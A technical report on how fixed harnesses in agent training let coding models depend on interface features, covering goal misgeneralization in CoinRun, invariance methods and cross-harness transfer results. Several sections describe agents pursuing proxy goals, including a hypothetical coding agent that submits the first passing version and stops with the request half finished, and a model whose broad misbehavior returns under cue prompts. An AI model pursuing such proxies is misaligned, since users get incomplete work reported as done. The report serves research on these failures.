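# Fixed harnesses and interaction formats in the training of language-model agents

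## What a harness is and which parts of it stay fixed in training

A language-model agent is a language model connected to software that lets it carry out tasks over many steps. The model only produces text. The surrounding software, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions, runs them, and returns the results as new text for the model to read. In coding agents, the best-studied kind, these actions include shell commands and file edits. Developers train these models on many recorded or attempted tasks. The tasks usually vary widely, but the harness often stays the same. A model could therefore come to rely on features of the harness that are irrelevant to the tasks, because those features never changed during training.

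### Model, task, environment and harness

A model is a function from text to text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model has no memory between calls and can output a request for a tool call but can't run the tool. *ClawGym II* (Song, Bai and colleagues, 2026) represents a task as a pair, *q* = (*u*, *W*₀), where *u* is the user's instruction and *W*₀ is the initial workspace, which consists of the files, documents and running services that the agent starts with. The environment is the running workspace, which changes as the agent acts. A check on the final workspace, such as a suite of tests, produces the score.

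The harness sits between the environment and the model. In the notation of Song and colleagues, one step is

(*W*ₜ₊₁, *o*ₜ₊₁, *c*ₜ₊₁) = *H*(*W*ₜ, *c*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

The harness *H* takes the current workspace, its own record of the context *c*, and the model's action *a*. It returns a changed workspace, an updated record, and the observation *o* that the model reads next. Two harnesses that run the same action from the same starting workspace can still give the model different text.

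Environment and harness are easily confused, partly because reinforcement learning uses "environment" for anything that takes an action and returns an observation, which from the model's side includes the harness. A developer can therefore truthfully report training in a thousand environments when only the code repositories varied and the tools stayed the same. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) offers a more useful distinction. It defines the harness as the software layer that mediates between model and environment, excluding the model's weights and the codebase under repair. Harbor, a framework for running agents in sandboxes, has the same separation in its code. According to Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments*, users can combine any task with any harness and any sandbox. Some cases are harder to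 classify, including the sandbox itself. Gertler and colleagues count it as part of the harness because its restrictions affect what an agent can do, while others would put it with the environment. As a rough test, a change belongs to the harness if the same finished solution would still pass after it. For example, a correct bug fix would still pass if the editing tool were renamed, but not if the bug were replaced with a different one.

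Many papers call the harness a "scaffold". Hugging Face's glossary separates the terms, using "scaffold" for what the model works from (instructions, tool descriptions, output format) and "harness" for the loop that runs the model. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) uses "scaffold" for the whole layer between the model and the world. Gertler and colleagues point out that harnesses keep reassembling the scaffold's contents during a run, so the two don't stay separate for long. Because a model in training receives only their combined output, this report uses "harness" for both.

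### The parts that can vary

There is no agreed list of a harness's parts. Gertler and colleagues list eight, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists six, and *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) treats four as essential. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists five: system prompt, tool interface, observation, context management and workflow. This list suits questions about training best because a trainer can change each part without changing the task. The horizon, meaning the number of turns or tokens an agent may use before the episode ends, is worth adding as a sixth part. Most lists include it in the control loop.

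Each run begins with the system prompt, followed by the individual task inside a template. In the version of OpenHands that *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026) reproduces, the system prompt gives pages of advice on efficiency, version control and troubleshooting. The template puts each bug report between the same pair of tags and follows it with numbered phases of work. The same text therefore surrounds every bug report that a model trains on in this format.

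The action space is the set of things the agent can do. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness with an interchangeable action space. One version offered eight tools for tasks such as reading, editing and searching, and the other offered only bash, the standard command shell. Models that were weak at bash did better with the dedicated tools, while the others did well with bash alone and at lower cost. The comparison changes several things at once, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge, because their editing tools also refuse to change a file that the agent hasn't read. Harnesses can also differ in tool-call syntax. One may expect an edit as a JSON object and another may expect the same edit as tagged text, and a parser built for one format can fail on the other.

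The harness also determines the form in which results come back. It may add line numbers or an exit code, and it may cut long output. Fan and colleagues' harness runs a quick check after each edit to a Python file and appends any errors to the result, so the result can report an undefined name before the model runs any code. In a harness without this check, the absence of reported errors after an edit is not evidence that the file is free of such errors.

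Long runs produce more text than a model can read at once, so they need context management. Fan and colleagues distinguish elision, which replaces an old tool result with a short stub; recall, which lets the model retrieve the original; and summarization, which condenses old messages into a running summary. Their combined policy elides when the context reaches a first length threshold and summarizes when it reaches a second. Most of the benefit came from preventing runs from failing when the context overflowed, and the models rarely used recall.

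Workflow is the order of work that the harness imposes, including planning phases, retries and delegation of subtasks to other agents. When planning is switched on, Fan and colleagues' harness prompts the model for a plan before the first action and shows it the current plan on every later turn. If the agent repeats an identical call, the harness also inserts a reminder to try something else. An agent trained with such reminders may or may not be able to get unstuck without them.

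Finally, every harness needs a stopping rule, which defines what counts as finished and what happens when the agent runs out of turns. Gertler and colleagues would add the permission model, which defines which actions run automatically, which need a person's approval and which are forbidden. These permission rules matter more for safety than for scores.

### One bug fix under two harnesses

OpenHands and mini-swe-agent lie near opposite ends of the range. *OpenHands* (2024) introduced an open platform where agents run Python and shell commands in a sandbox, and later versions added more structured tools. Papers use the name for several different interfaces. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) specifies a shell, a file editor and a tool for finishing; *Hindsight Hint Distillation* also includes a tool for recording thoughts; *Vibe Code Bench* (2026) lists seven tools, including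 a browser. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) describes a later redesign that puts tools and workspaces in separate packages.

mini-swe-agent comes from the Princeton and Stanford team behind SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. The core agent takes about 100 lines of Python, bash is its only tool, and each step simply adds to one linear history, according to the project page of mini-swe-agent.

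Suppose a method that should list pages 1 to 4 stops at 3, because a programmer wrote `range(1, self.num_pages)` where the upper limit should be one higher. The following turns are invented, but they follow the formats of the two harnesses. Under version 2 of mini-swe-agent, the model writes a sentence of reasoning and calls bash with this argument:

```
{"command": "sed -i 's/range(1, self.num_pages)/range(1, self.num_pages + 1)/' pager.py && python check_pages.py"}
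```

The command edits the file and runs a small check script. The harness returns the exit code and whatever the command printed:

```
<returncode>0</returncode>
<output>
[1, 2, 3, 4]
</output>
```

Under OpenHands, in the text format that *Hindsight Hint Distillation* documents, the model would normally use the editor:

```
<function=str_replace_editor>
<parameter=command>str_replace</parameter>
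<parameter=path>/testbed/pager.py</parameter>
<parameter=old_str>range(1, self.num_pages)</parameter>
<parameter=new_str>range(1, self.num_pages + 1)</parameter>
</function>
```

The result names the tool and shows the changed lines:

```
EXECUTION RESULT of [str_replace_editor]:
The file /testbed/pager.py has been edited.
    12    def page_range(self):
    13        return range(1, self.num_pages + 1)
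```

Both agents make the same repair, and it would pass the same tests. The OpenHands agent has seen its edit but needs another turn to run the check, while the mini-swe-agent agent has run the check but hasn't seen its edit. The OpenHands editor also rejects an edit if the old text occurs twice in the file, whereas the `sed` command would change it on every line where it occurs, without a warning.

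Less visible differences can do more damage. In this version of OpenHands the shell session persists, so a change of directory carries over to later commands. *MiniSWE-Agent Scaffold* (2026), a walk-through of the version 2 source code, shows that mini-swe-agent runs every command in a fresh subshell, so a change of directory is lost. An agent used to the OpenHands shell would look for its files in the wrong place. When output exceeds 10,000 characters, mini-swe-agent shows the model only the first and last 5,000, with advice to print less. An OpenHands agent ends a run with a dedicated finish call, whereas a mini-swe-agent run ends when a command succeeds and its output begins with a prescribed line, followed by the patch. A mini-swe-agent run also ends if it exceeds a limit on steps or cost.

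Even mini-swe-agent, a small harness, has more than one interaction format. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) uses a lightly modified mini-swe-agent prompt that requires exactly one block of bash code per reply, written as ordinary text. EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, offers both this style and formal tool calls. Saying that a model was trained "with mini-swe-agent" therefore does not specify the exact format.

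Three other harnesses come up often in this literature. Claude Code is Anthropic's closed-source coding agent, and OpenCode is an open-source counterpart that works with models from many providers. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) describes a dedicated planning phase in both. OpenClaw is a general-purpose harness for personal-assistant tasks. Researchers commonly treat such finished products as black boxes and use them whole. In a white-box harness, the trainer can change the parts separately.

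### How agents learn from their runs

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate recorded runs, known as trajectories. For *Hindsight Hint Distillation*, a stronger model, Kimi-K2, attempted a set of coding problems twice under OpenHands. The researchers discarded the failed runs and trained their own model on the successful ones. At each step, training raises the probability of the stronger model's action given everything earlier in the run, including the system prompt, the template and every observation in the harness's own format. The model is also trained to imitate the syntax of each action.

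Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model without recorded answers. The model attempts a task, a check scores the outcome, and the algorithm makes the actions in better-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from fixed rules, such as whether the tests pass, or from another model that grades the result. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm, trains a second model to estimate how well a run is likely to end from its current state and credits each action relative to that estimate. It also limits how much one update can change the model. In RL, an agent's "policy" is the probability it gives to each action in each situation. In both PPO and the algorithm described next, only text that the model wrote counts toward the update. The model isn't trained to reproduce text from the harness, but every choice it makes depends on that text.

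Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the second model and compares several attempts at one task. If attempt *i* receives reward *Rᵢ*, its advantage is

*Aᵢ* = (*Rᵢ* − *μ*) / (*σ* + *ε*),

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Say that two of eight attempts pass and earn 1, while six fail and earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes the actions in the two successful runs more likely and those in the failed runs less likely. If all eight pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing about success.

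Domain randomization limits what a policy can come to depend on by varying features that are irrelevant to the task. Roboticists who train in simulation vary the lighting, colors and surface textures, so that a robot arm can't succeed by tracking, say, one particular shade of table. A policy that depends on one value of these features fails too often for training to reinforce it. For agents, the equivalent is to vary the harness while keeping the tasks the same, and Bai and colleagues note several recent efforts of this kind. The analogy is imperfect because some harness features matter to the task. A shell tool's name is irrelevant, but whether the shell keeps its working directory between commands changes which commands work. The agent has to find out how the current harness behaves and act accordingly, which is harder to learn than ignoring color.

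### Why training so often uses one harness

Much of the uniformity comes from shared data. Thangarajah and colleagues report that four open collections of coding trajectories, SWE-Gym, Nebius, SWE-Lego and CoderForge, were produced only with OpenHands, so anyone who fine-tunes on them inherits that choice of harness. In one exception, *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) collected 107,000 trajectories across two harnesses, OpenHands and mini-swe-agent, though they too observe that datasets and training recipes are often tied to one harness or infrastructure.

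Integration also takes a lot of work, particularly for RL. With mini-swe-agent, the record of a run is the same list of messages that the model saw, so it can go almost straight into training. A complex product gives no such record, so Song and colleagues had to place a proxy between the harness and the model to capture every call. The calls arrived in fragments because the harness could shorten the history midway, start a subagent or repeat a failed request. The researchers reassembled them into a tree of shared histories and filtered out the branches that were unsuitable for training. They eventually trained through both OpenClaw and Claude Code, which shows that integration is laborious but possible. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from a model developer, adds that production harnesses fit RL poorly because their modules are so tightly coupled that a trainer can't vary one mechanism without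 changing others.

Some uniformity is deliberate. Companies that sell a model together with a coding product have an obvious reason to train the model with that product. SWE-bench uses mini-swe-agent for every model on one of its leaderboards so that differences in score reflect the models. Its developers also recommend mini-swe-agent to people who want to train without overfitting to one scaffold. A small harness gives a model fewer peculiarities to pick up, but a model trained only on mini-swe-agent is still trained on a single harness, with its fresh subshells and prescribed last line.

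Bai and colleagues note that efforts to scale up the number of tasks or environments often keep the harness fixed, so the data can grow a hundredfold without adding a second way to edit a file. A high score under the training harness could therefore mean that the agent has learned the task itself, or only that it has learned to do the task through one interface. Thangarajah and colleagues found that fine-tuned models often lose much of their advantage under a different harness, which makes it hard to assume that they have learned the task itself.

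## Why training cannot separate a fixed feature from a needed one

More training data from the same harness can't show whether an agent has learned the task or only one interface to it, because the two kinds of agent behave differently only under conditions that the data never include. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem, in which observations are not enough to tell which of several explanations is correct. Something other than the reward therefore determines which kind of agent training produces.

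### Two policies with the same reward

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, with states, actions, a reward, and rules for how actions change the state. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a contextual version, which adds a variable called the context. The context determines the details of one instance of the task and stays the same throughout an episode. In a video game, it might be the random seed that generates a level. Training uses one set of contexts and testing uses another. The generalization gap is the average return in training minus the average return in testing.

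For a language-model agent, the context can be a pair (*x*, *c*). Here *c* is one harness feature, such as the name of the editing tool, and *x* is the task along with everything else that varies. If *c* has the value *c*₀ in every training environment, the training return of a policy *π* is

*J*(*π*) = E*ₓ*[*R*(*π*; *x*, *c*₀)],

the average over *x* of the return at *c*₀. Now take two policies that act identically whenever *c* = *c*₀. Policy A ignores *c*. Policy B works only at *c*₀ and does something else, possibly useless, at any other value. Every term in the average contains *c*₀, so *J*(A) = *J*(B) exactly. Adding tasks adds new values of *x*, but the new terms contain *c*₀ as well. The same holds for SFT, since both policies give every recorded action the same probability and so have the same loss.

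The choice between them therefore depends on the learner's prior, which includes everything apart from the training data that affects the outcome, such as the starting weights, the architecture and the update rule. Kirk and colleagues make the more general point that, without further assumptions about how training and test contexts relate, it is easy to construct cases in which no method could generalize.

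Their model needs adjusting here because it assumes that the same actions are available in every context, whereas a change of harness can replace an editor with a shell. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (Mu, Shen and Shu, 2026) avoids this problem by separating text from actions. It defines an action's probability as the sum of the probabilities of all replies that the harness decodes to it. The language model always outputs text, so the contextual model still applies, but the same weights can produce different actions under two harnesses.

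Some illustrative numbers show what happens when *c* varies. Suppose A and B both solve 70% of training tasks. When *c* changes, A stays at 70% and B falls to 20%. If a share *p* of the training tasks has the new value, A still earns 70%, while B earns

0.70 × (1 − *p*) + 0.20 × *p* = 0.70 − 0.50*p*.

At *p* = 0, the two score the same. At *p* = 0.1, B scores 65%, and training can use the 5-point difference to favor the better one. At *p* = 0.01, the difference is half a point.

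The algorithm also affects whether training can use the difference. A GRPO group provides no training signal if every attempt in it fails. With eight attempts under one harness and a success rate of 20%, all eight fail in about 17% of groups (0.8⁸). If B solved only 2% of tasks at the new value, all eight would fail in about 85% of groups, so a stronger dependence on the constant can be harder to correct.

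Training on two values of *c* also doesn't guarantee that the agent ignores *c*. A policy that works at both values and fails at all others would earn the same 70% as A. Each added value rules out only the policies that fail at that value.

### What gradient descent does with a fixed feature

A prior could favor policy A, and a constant would then do little damage. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) gives reasons to doubt that this happens automatically. It studies agents that come to depend on parts of an observation that are irrelevant to the task. In the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, the researchers rewarded agents for moving forward through 47 levels. Maps of the pixels that influenced the agent's choices highlighted the timer in the corner of the screen, which changes as the level progresses. An agent that saw only the scoreboard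 area containing the timer still reached the training target. When the researchers blacked out this area during training, mean reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs.

A coding harness that reported the number of turns remaining could have a similar effect. If successful training runs usually finished around turn 30, an agent might learn to stop when the counter reached a certain number, whether or not the code was ready.

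Song, Jiang and colleagues write the observation as *h*(*f*(*s*), *g*(*s*)), where *f* presents the state *s* the same way on every level, *g* presents it in a way specific to one level, and *h* combines the two. They show that a linear policy trained on a single level can rely on *f*, on *g* or on any mixture of them and perform equally well in training.

A version with two numbers shows why. Let the observation be (*s*, *s*), where the first number comes from *f* and the second from *g*, and let the correct action be *s*. The policy computes *k*₁*s* + *k*₂*s*, which is correct whenever *k*₁ + *k*₂ = 1. Both weights receive the same gradient, so their difference never changes. If both start at zero, both end at one half. If a new harness then puts 0 in the second position, the action is half as large as it should be. If it instead reverses the sign of the second number, the terms cancel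 and the agent does nothing.

In the simplest problem that Song, Jiang and colleagues analyze, gradient descent from zero on *m* training levels follows the same pattern, putting a share *m*/(*m* + 1) of the correct weight on the part that generalizes, which is half for one level and 90% for nine. From a random start, training also leaves some of the initial weights on irrelevant features in place, because the gradient never changes them. In their other experiments, adding layers to a linear policy narrowed the generalization gap, even though the extra layers didn't let the policy compute anything new. Architecture is part of the prior, so it can help, but results from small control problems can't show how much it helps in a large language model.

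Unlike the game timer, many harness constants, such as the system prompt, don't change during an episode. Such a constant carries no information about the state, but it adds the same contribution to every calculation, and training adjusts the other weights with that contribution included. Removing the constant can therefore shift decisions that seem unrelated to it.

### The coin at the end of the level

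The best-known demonstration that a feature that stays fixed in training can change what an agent pursues comes from CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train agents on procedurally generated levels. An agent starts on the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and going to the right-hand end were the same behavior. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

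The levels varied a great deal, but not in the one respect that distinguished the two goals. In a further test, the researchers let agents pass through the wall at the end of the level. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, the agent kept moving right, although the model that PPO uses to estimate outcomes gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. Training with a single reward had therefore produced two different proxies for the coin in two parts of the same system.

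Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, either because the proxies depend on simpler features or because they provide more frequent feedback. In one maze experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward fit both choices equally well, so the preference for color over shape came from the prior.

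A small amount of variation can correct this. When the coin's position was random in 2% of training levels, agents went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level could find coins anywhere.

In another maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, however, the reward moved around within a region in one corner, and agents kept using location as a proxy until that region was quite large, even though this lowered their reward. In a similar maze in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), agents trained on randomly sampled levels still learned the wrong goal when 1% of levels distinguished the goal from the proxy. Agents learned the right goal when the training method selected levels where they fell furthest short of the best possible return. The 5-point difference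 in the earlier example therefore makes correction possible but doesn't guarantee it.

### Three failures that look alike in a score

A harness version of CoinRun needs an event that always accompanies success. Suppose every training episode ends when the agent calls a tool named `submit`, and the harness then runs the tests and assigns the reward. The intended goal is a repaired program, and a possible proxy is an accepted submission. The two always occur together in training because a repair earns nothing unless the agent submits it.

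The analogy with CoinRun isn't exact, because reaching the end of the level was always rewarded, while a submission is rewarded only if the tests pass. Training would therefore discourage an agent from submitting at random, and any proxy that remains after training has to include passing the tests. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally covers this kind of case, where the reward comes from an evaluation mechanism. An agent may learn to predict the mechanism's verdict instead of the intended goal, even if every verdict in training was correct.

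Now suppose that the success rate falls from 70% to 20% in a new harness. At least three things could have happened.

An agent may do worse in a new harness only because the syntax is unfamiliar. Suppose the new harness has no `submit` tool and ends the run when the agent sends an ordinary message. The agent fixes the bug, calls `submit`, gets an error, and repeats the call until it runs out of turns. Its coding skill is intact, so a sentence explaining how to finish or a little practice should recover most of the lost performance.

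Alternatively, the missing tool may have been a cue. If the agent learned to rerun the tests whenever `submit` was in its list of tools, it may stop rerunning them once the tool is gone. Its calls are still valid, but its patches get worse. Restoring the cue brings the habit back, even if nothing else about the harness changes.

Finally, the agent may be pursuing a proxy, such as an accepted submission. This would be easiest to see in a harness where `submit` only saves a checkpoint and the user expects the work to continue. The agent would submit the first version that passes and stop, with half the request unfinished. Explaining the syntax again wouldn't help, because the agent already uses the tools competently.

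Success rates alone can't distinguish these cases. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin and moved right past it, so the small difference may only mean that it was better at staying alive, not that it had partial skill at finding coins.

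Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test to distinguish an agent that pursues the wrong goal from one that has lost its ability. The test compares how probable the agent's run is under a mixture of goal-seeking policies and under a mixture of policies with no goal. In a small grid world, it gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the wrong square was goal-seeking, and a probability of 0.07 that an agent that had memorized a route and got lost was. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. For a coding agent, it is more practical to read the transcripts and restore one feature at a time.

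*CHART* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence of cues in language models. The researchers trained a search agent under one prompt until it ran several searches at once on 91% of turns. The trained agent did so on 45% of turns under other prompts that asked for the same behavior and on 2% under prompts that didn't.

A safety technique called inoculation prompting deliberately adds a constant to the training prompts. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it misbehave much more broadly. In one experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model on such code with a system prompt calling it a malicious, evil assistant. The broader misbehavior didn't appear under default prompts, but it returned under "You are evil" and, to some degree, even under "You write secure code". Unlike the inoculation prompt, most harness features don't describe the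 behavior they accompany, so they may be weaker cues.

The visible similarity between two prompts may also be a poor guide to whether a cue will work. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared prompts by the internal states they produced in the model. Prompts whose states were closer to the training state brought back more of the suppressed behavior, and this closeness predicted the effect better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The result is correlational and covers two behaviors in one family of models.

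Evidence for harness-related proxies is weaker, since the CoinRun agents were small networks playing a video game. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the developers of a coding model, describes models that rely on the training harness's stopping conditions and on when it prompts them to reflect. In harnesses without this support, they fail to plan on their own. They could fail because a cue is missing or because they never learned a skill that the harness always supplied, and neither explanation requires a proxy goal.

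### Why invariance methods keep the constant

One family of methods tries to remove irrelevant features by looking for relationships that hold everywhere. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate the problem with a classifier that recognizes cows by the green pasture behind them. If 80% of the cows in one set of photographs stand on grass and 90% in another, the link between cows and grass varies, while the link between cows and their shape doesn't. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) keeps the two sets separate and looks for a representation Φ of the input *X* on which a single classifier is optimal in every training environment at once. For common loss functions, this means that

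E[*Yᵉ* | Φ(*Xᵉ*) = *h*]

is the same in every environment *e*, for each value *h* that all the environments share. Here *Y* is the correct answer.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimization (IRM) on handwritten digits that they had colored red or green. Color matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training environments and 17.1% on the test, while IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%. IRM could discard color because the match rate differed between the two training environments. If the rate had been 90% in both, color would have been a stable predictor and IRM would have had no basis for discarding it.

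A harness constant is an extreme case of this because it is invariant by construction. If a representation *z* satisfies the condition, it still does after the feature *c* is added, because *c* equals *c*₀ in every training environment and conditioning on (*z*, *c*₀) is the same as conditioning on *z*. The condition also doesn't restrict what the model does at other values of *c*, because no training environment contains them. Langosco and colleagues suggest that invariance methods might reduce goal misgeneralization, but in CoinRun this would only work if the coin's position varied between training environments.

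Arjovsky and colleagues say their method needs diverse environments. In their linear analysis, each sufficiently different environment removes one degree of freedom from the set of possible solutions. Two random halves of one dataset don't count as different environments. By that standard, code repositories that share a harness count as one environment for any question about the harness.

Later work tries to filter out features that are both invariant and spurious. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) adds a second criterion to IRM for this purpose. Any such criterion needs information that comparing environments doesn't provide. In the synthetic tasks of Song, Jiang and colleagues, penalizing the weights applied to the irrelevant part of the observation easily solves the problem, but someone has to identify that part first.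 Harness developers often can, because they know, for example, that a tool's name is arbitrary. They can then vary the name directly, which is the idea behind domain randomization.

### Two replies

The argument so far treats the prior as unknown, but a language model has already seen function calls, shell sessions and configuration files in many formats during pretraining. Its prior may therefore strongly favor policies that ignore superficial differences.

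Mu and colleagues' analysis shows how pretraining enters the result. Many RL methods penalize a model for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before RL. The best policy under such a penalty is

*π**(*a* | *s*) ∝ *π*ref(*a* | *s*) · exp(*Q**(*s*, *a*)/*τ*),

where *π*ref is the reference policy, *Q** is the long-term value of action *a* in state *s*, and *τ* is the strength of the penalty. The reference policy therefore continues to influence which actions the model prefers. However, training normally computes the penalty only on the runs it collects, all of which use the training harness. Nothing directly holds the model to its earlier behavior in a harness that it never sees.

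If pretraining protects the model, a new harness should lower performance only slightly when its format is common in ordinary text and more when it is unusual. Failures should mostly come from unfamiliar syntax, and a trained model should keep most of its advantage over the base model. An experiment by Mu and colleagues challenges the first prediction. They trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, on simple web tasks and then changed only how the harness presented them. Showing the menu of actions as a list barely changed the success rate, which went from 85.0% to 86.0%. Reversing the order of the fields in a JSON observation cut it to 19.2%, although the order carried no information and every optimal decision stayed the same. Pretraining data surely contain JSON objects with fields in many orders, so familiarity with a format doesn't guarantee protection. A larger model might do better,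 but pretraining can't be assumed to protect it.

The other reply is that the agent may depend on the constant, but this doesn't matter if deployment uses the training harness, because the constant never changes. In Kirk and colleagues' terms, the generalization gap is zero when the test instances are identical to the training instances. An agent that goes to the end of the level will get the coin if the coin is always there. This is one practical reason to train in the harness that users will run.

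The reply predicts no loss until the harness changes. The loss can then be sudden, and training scores don't reveal it in advance because policies A and B score the same. The reply is therefore strongest for developers who control both the model and the harness and can retrain when either changes. It is weaker for a model that other people build products on. Zhang and colleagues point out that product teams constantly rewrite prompts, for example to add a persona, translate them or impose an output format. The reply also requires every constant to stay the same, including undocumented ones such as the length at which the harness cuts off output.

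## Models trained under one harness and tested under another

Testing a model under a second harness can reveal a dependence on the training harness that training scores don't show. Researchers train a model under one harness, test it on the same tasks under both, and subtract one score from the other to get the transfer gap. The gap alone is ambiguous because some harnesses are harder for every model. To interpret it, researchers can compare the trained model's score under the new harness with two others. The untrained model's score shows whether training helped there, and the score of a model trained under the new harness shows how much training could have helped.

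Most of these experiments use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues that human annotators confirmed to be solvable. At that size, the standard error is about 1.8 points for a score near 20% and about 2.2 points for a score near 50%, so a difference of two or three points between single runs is weak evidence.

### Two training sets that differ only in the harness

Peng and colleagues varied the harness and held the rest of the training recipe fixed. They ran one teacher model, MiniMax-M2.5, under both mini-swe-agent and OpenHands on issues from SWE-rebench, a large collection of coding tasks with runnable tests. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on 12,000 successful trajectories from mini-swe-agent and another copy on 12,000 from OpenHands, then tested both copies under both harnesses.

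| Training harness | Tested under mini-swe-agent | Tested under OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| OpenHands | 28.0% | 53.5% |

The transfer gaps are 38.9 and 25.5 points. A difference in difficulty between the harnesses can't explain both, because the model trained on each harness scored higher there than the other model did. Comparing the models under the same harness removes this difference. The model trained on the other harness scored 34.5 points lower under OpenHands and 29.9 points lower under mini-swe-agent.

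Both copies started from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, which scored 22.0% under OpenHands before this training. After training on 12,000 examples of successful repairs under mini-swe-agent, it scored 19.0% under OpenHands. The 3-point decline is within sampling error, but there is no sign that the training helped. The 28.0% score under mini-swe-agent is harder to judge because the main results include no score for the untrained model under that harness. Two related models scored 8.0% and 14.0% under mini-swe-agent in tests by Thangarajah and colleagues, so the 28.0% may include a real gain, but those tests used different settings as well as different models.

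Peng and colleagues suggest that the OpenHands data transferred better because OpenHands has richer tools and more structured observations. A simpler possible explanation is that OpenHands includes a shell, so an agent trained there has already practiced the one tool that mini-swe-agent requires, whereas an agent trained on mini-swe-agent has never used the OpenHands editor. With one trained model per harness, the results can't distinguish between these explanations, and the asymmetry could be partly due to chance.

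They also conclude that neither model learned software skills that are independent of the harness, but success rates can't establish this. The 19.0% success rate under OpenHands shows that the model completed some tasks there, but not how many of its failures began with a call that the harness couldn't read.

### The same test on other groups' models

Peng and colleagues also tested two models from other groups and found two kinds of failure. Scale-SWE, which had a published score of 64.0% under OpenHands, produced malformed tool calls under mini-swe-agent and Kimi-CLI (a command-line agent from Moonshot AI) and got no valid score under either. OpenSWE-32B kept producing valid calls, but its score fell from 62.4% under OpenHands to 54.9% under mini-swe-agent and 3.6% under Kimi-CLI. Peng and colleagues' own model scored 45.0% under Kimi-CLI without having trained on it, so the harness is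 usable.

Peng and colleagues took the 62.4% from the original publication. Their transfer table lists it under OpenHands, but their main results table lists it under SWE-agent, a separate harness with tools for viewing and editing files. The 7.5-point drop to mini-swe-agent may therefore be a drop from SWE-agent rather than from OpenHands. This doesn't affect the contrast between 54.9% and 3.6%, because Peng and colleagues measured both themselves.

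They attribute both models' failures to training under a single harness. That may be right, but the failures need different remedies. A translator that rewrites Scale-SWE's calls into the expected syntax might recover much of its performance without retraining. OpenSWE-32B's calls already have the right form, so a translator wouldn't help it. It must be failing in some other way, such as misreading observations or stopping too early.

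### Does fine-tuning cause the divergence?

Thangarajah and colleagues compared more models on more harnesses. Their system, DCAS, intercepts the traffic between a harness and its usual model, translates the format and sends the request to a different model. This lets them run open models inside an unmodified Claude Code. They tested four fine-tuned models and their two base models. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from their scores.

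| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent | Spread in points | Spread as share of best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 | 21.0 | 72% |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 | 44.2 | 84% |
| SERA | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 | 27.8 | 51% |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 | 35.2 | 69% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct (base) | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 | 13.6 | 49% |
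| Nebius | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 | 29.3 | 59% |

SWE-Lego and Nebius trained on OpenHands trajectories. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) used SWE-agent. *Nex-N1* (Nex-AGI team, 2025) describes training data from more than 200 agent frameworks in seven tool-call formats, so the model's low scores can't come from exposure to only one harness.

Both base models have smaller spreads in points than any of the fine-tuned models, and Thangarajah and colleagues argue from this that fine-tuning causes the divergence. But higher scores leave more room for a spread. If training had doubled every score of the Qwen3-32B base model, its spread would have doubled from 21 points to 42 without the model becoming any more dependent on a particular harness.

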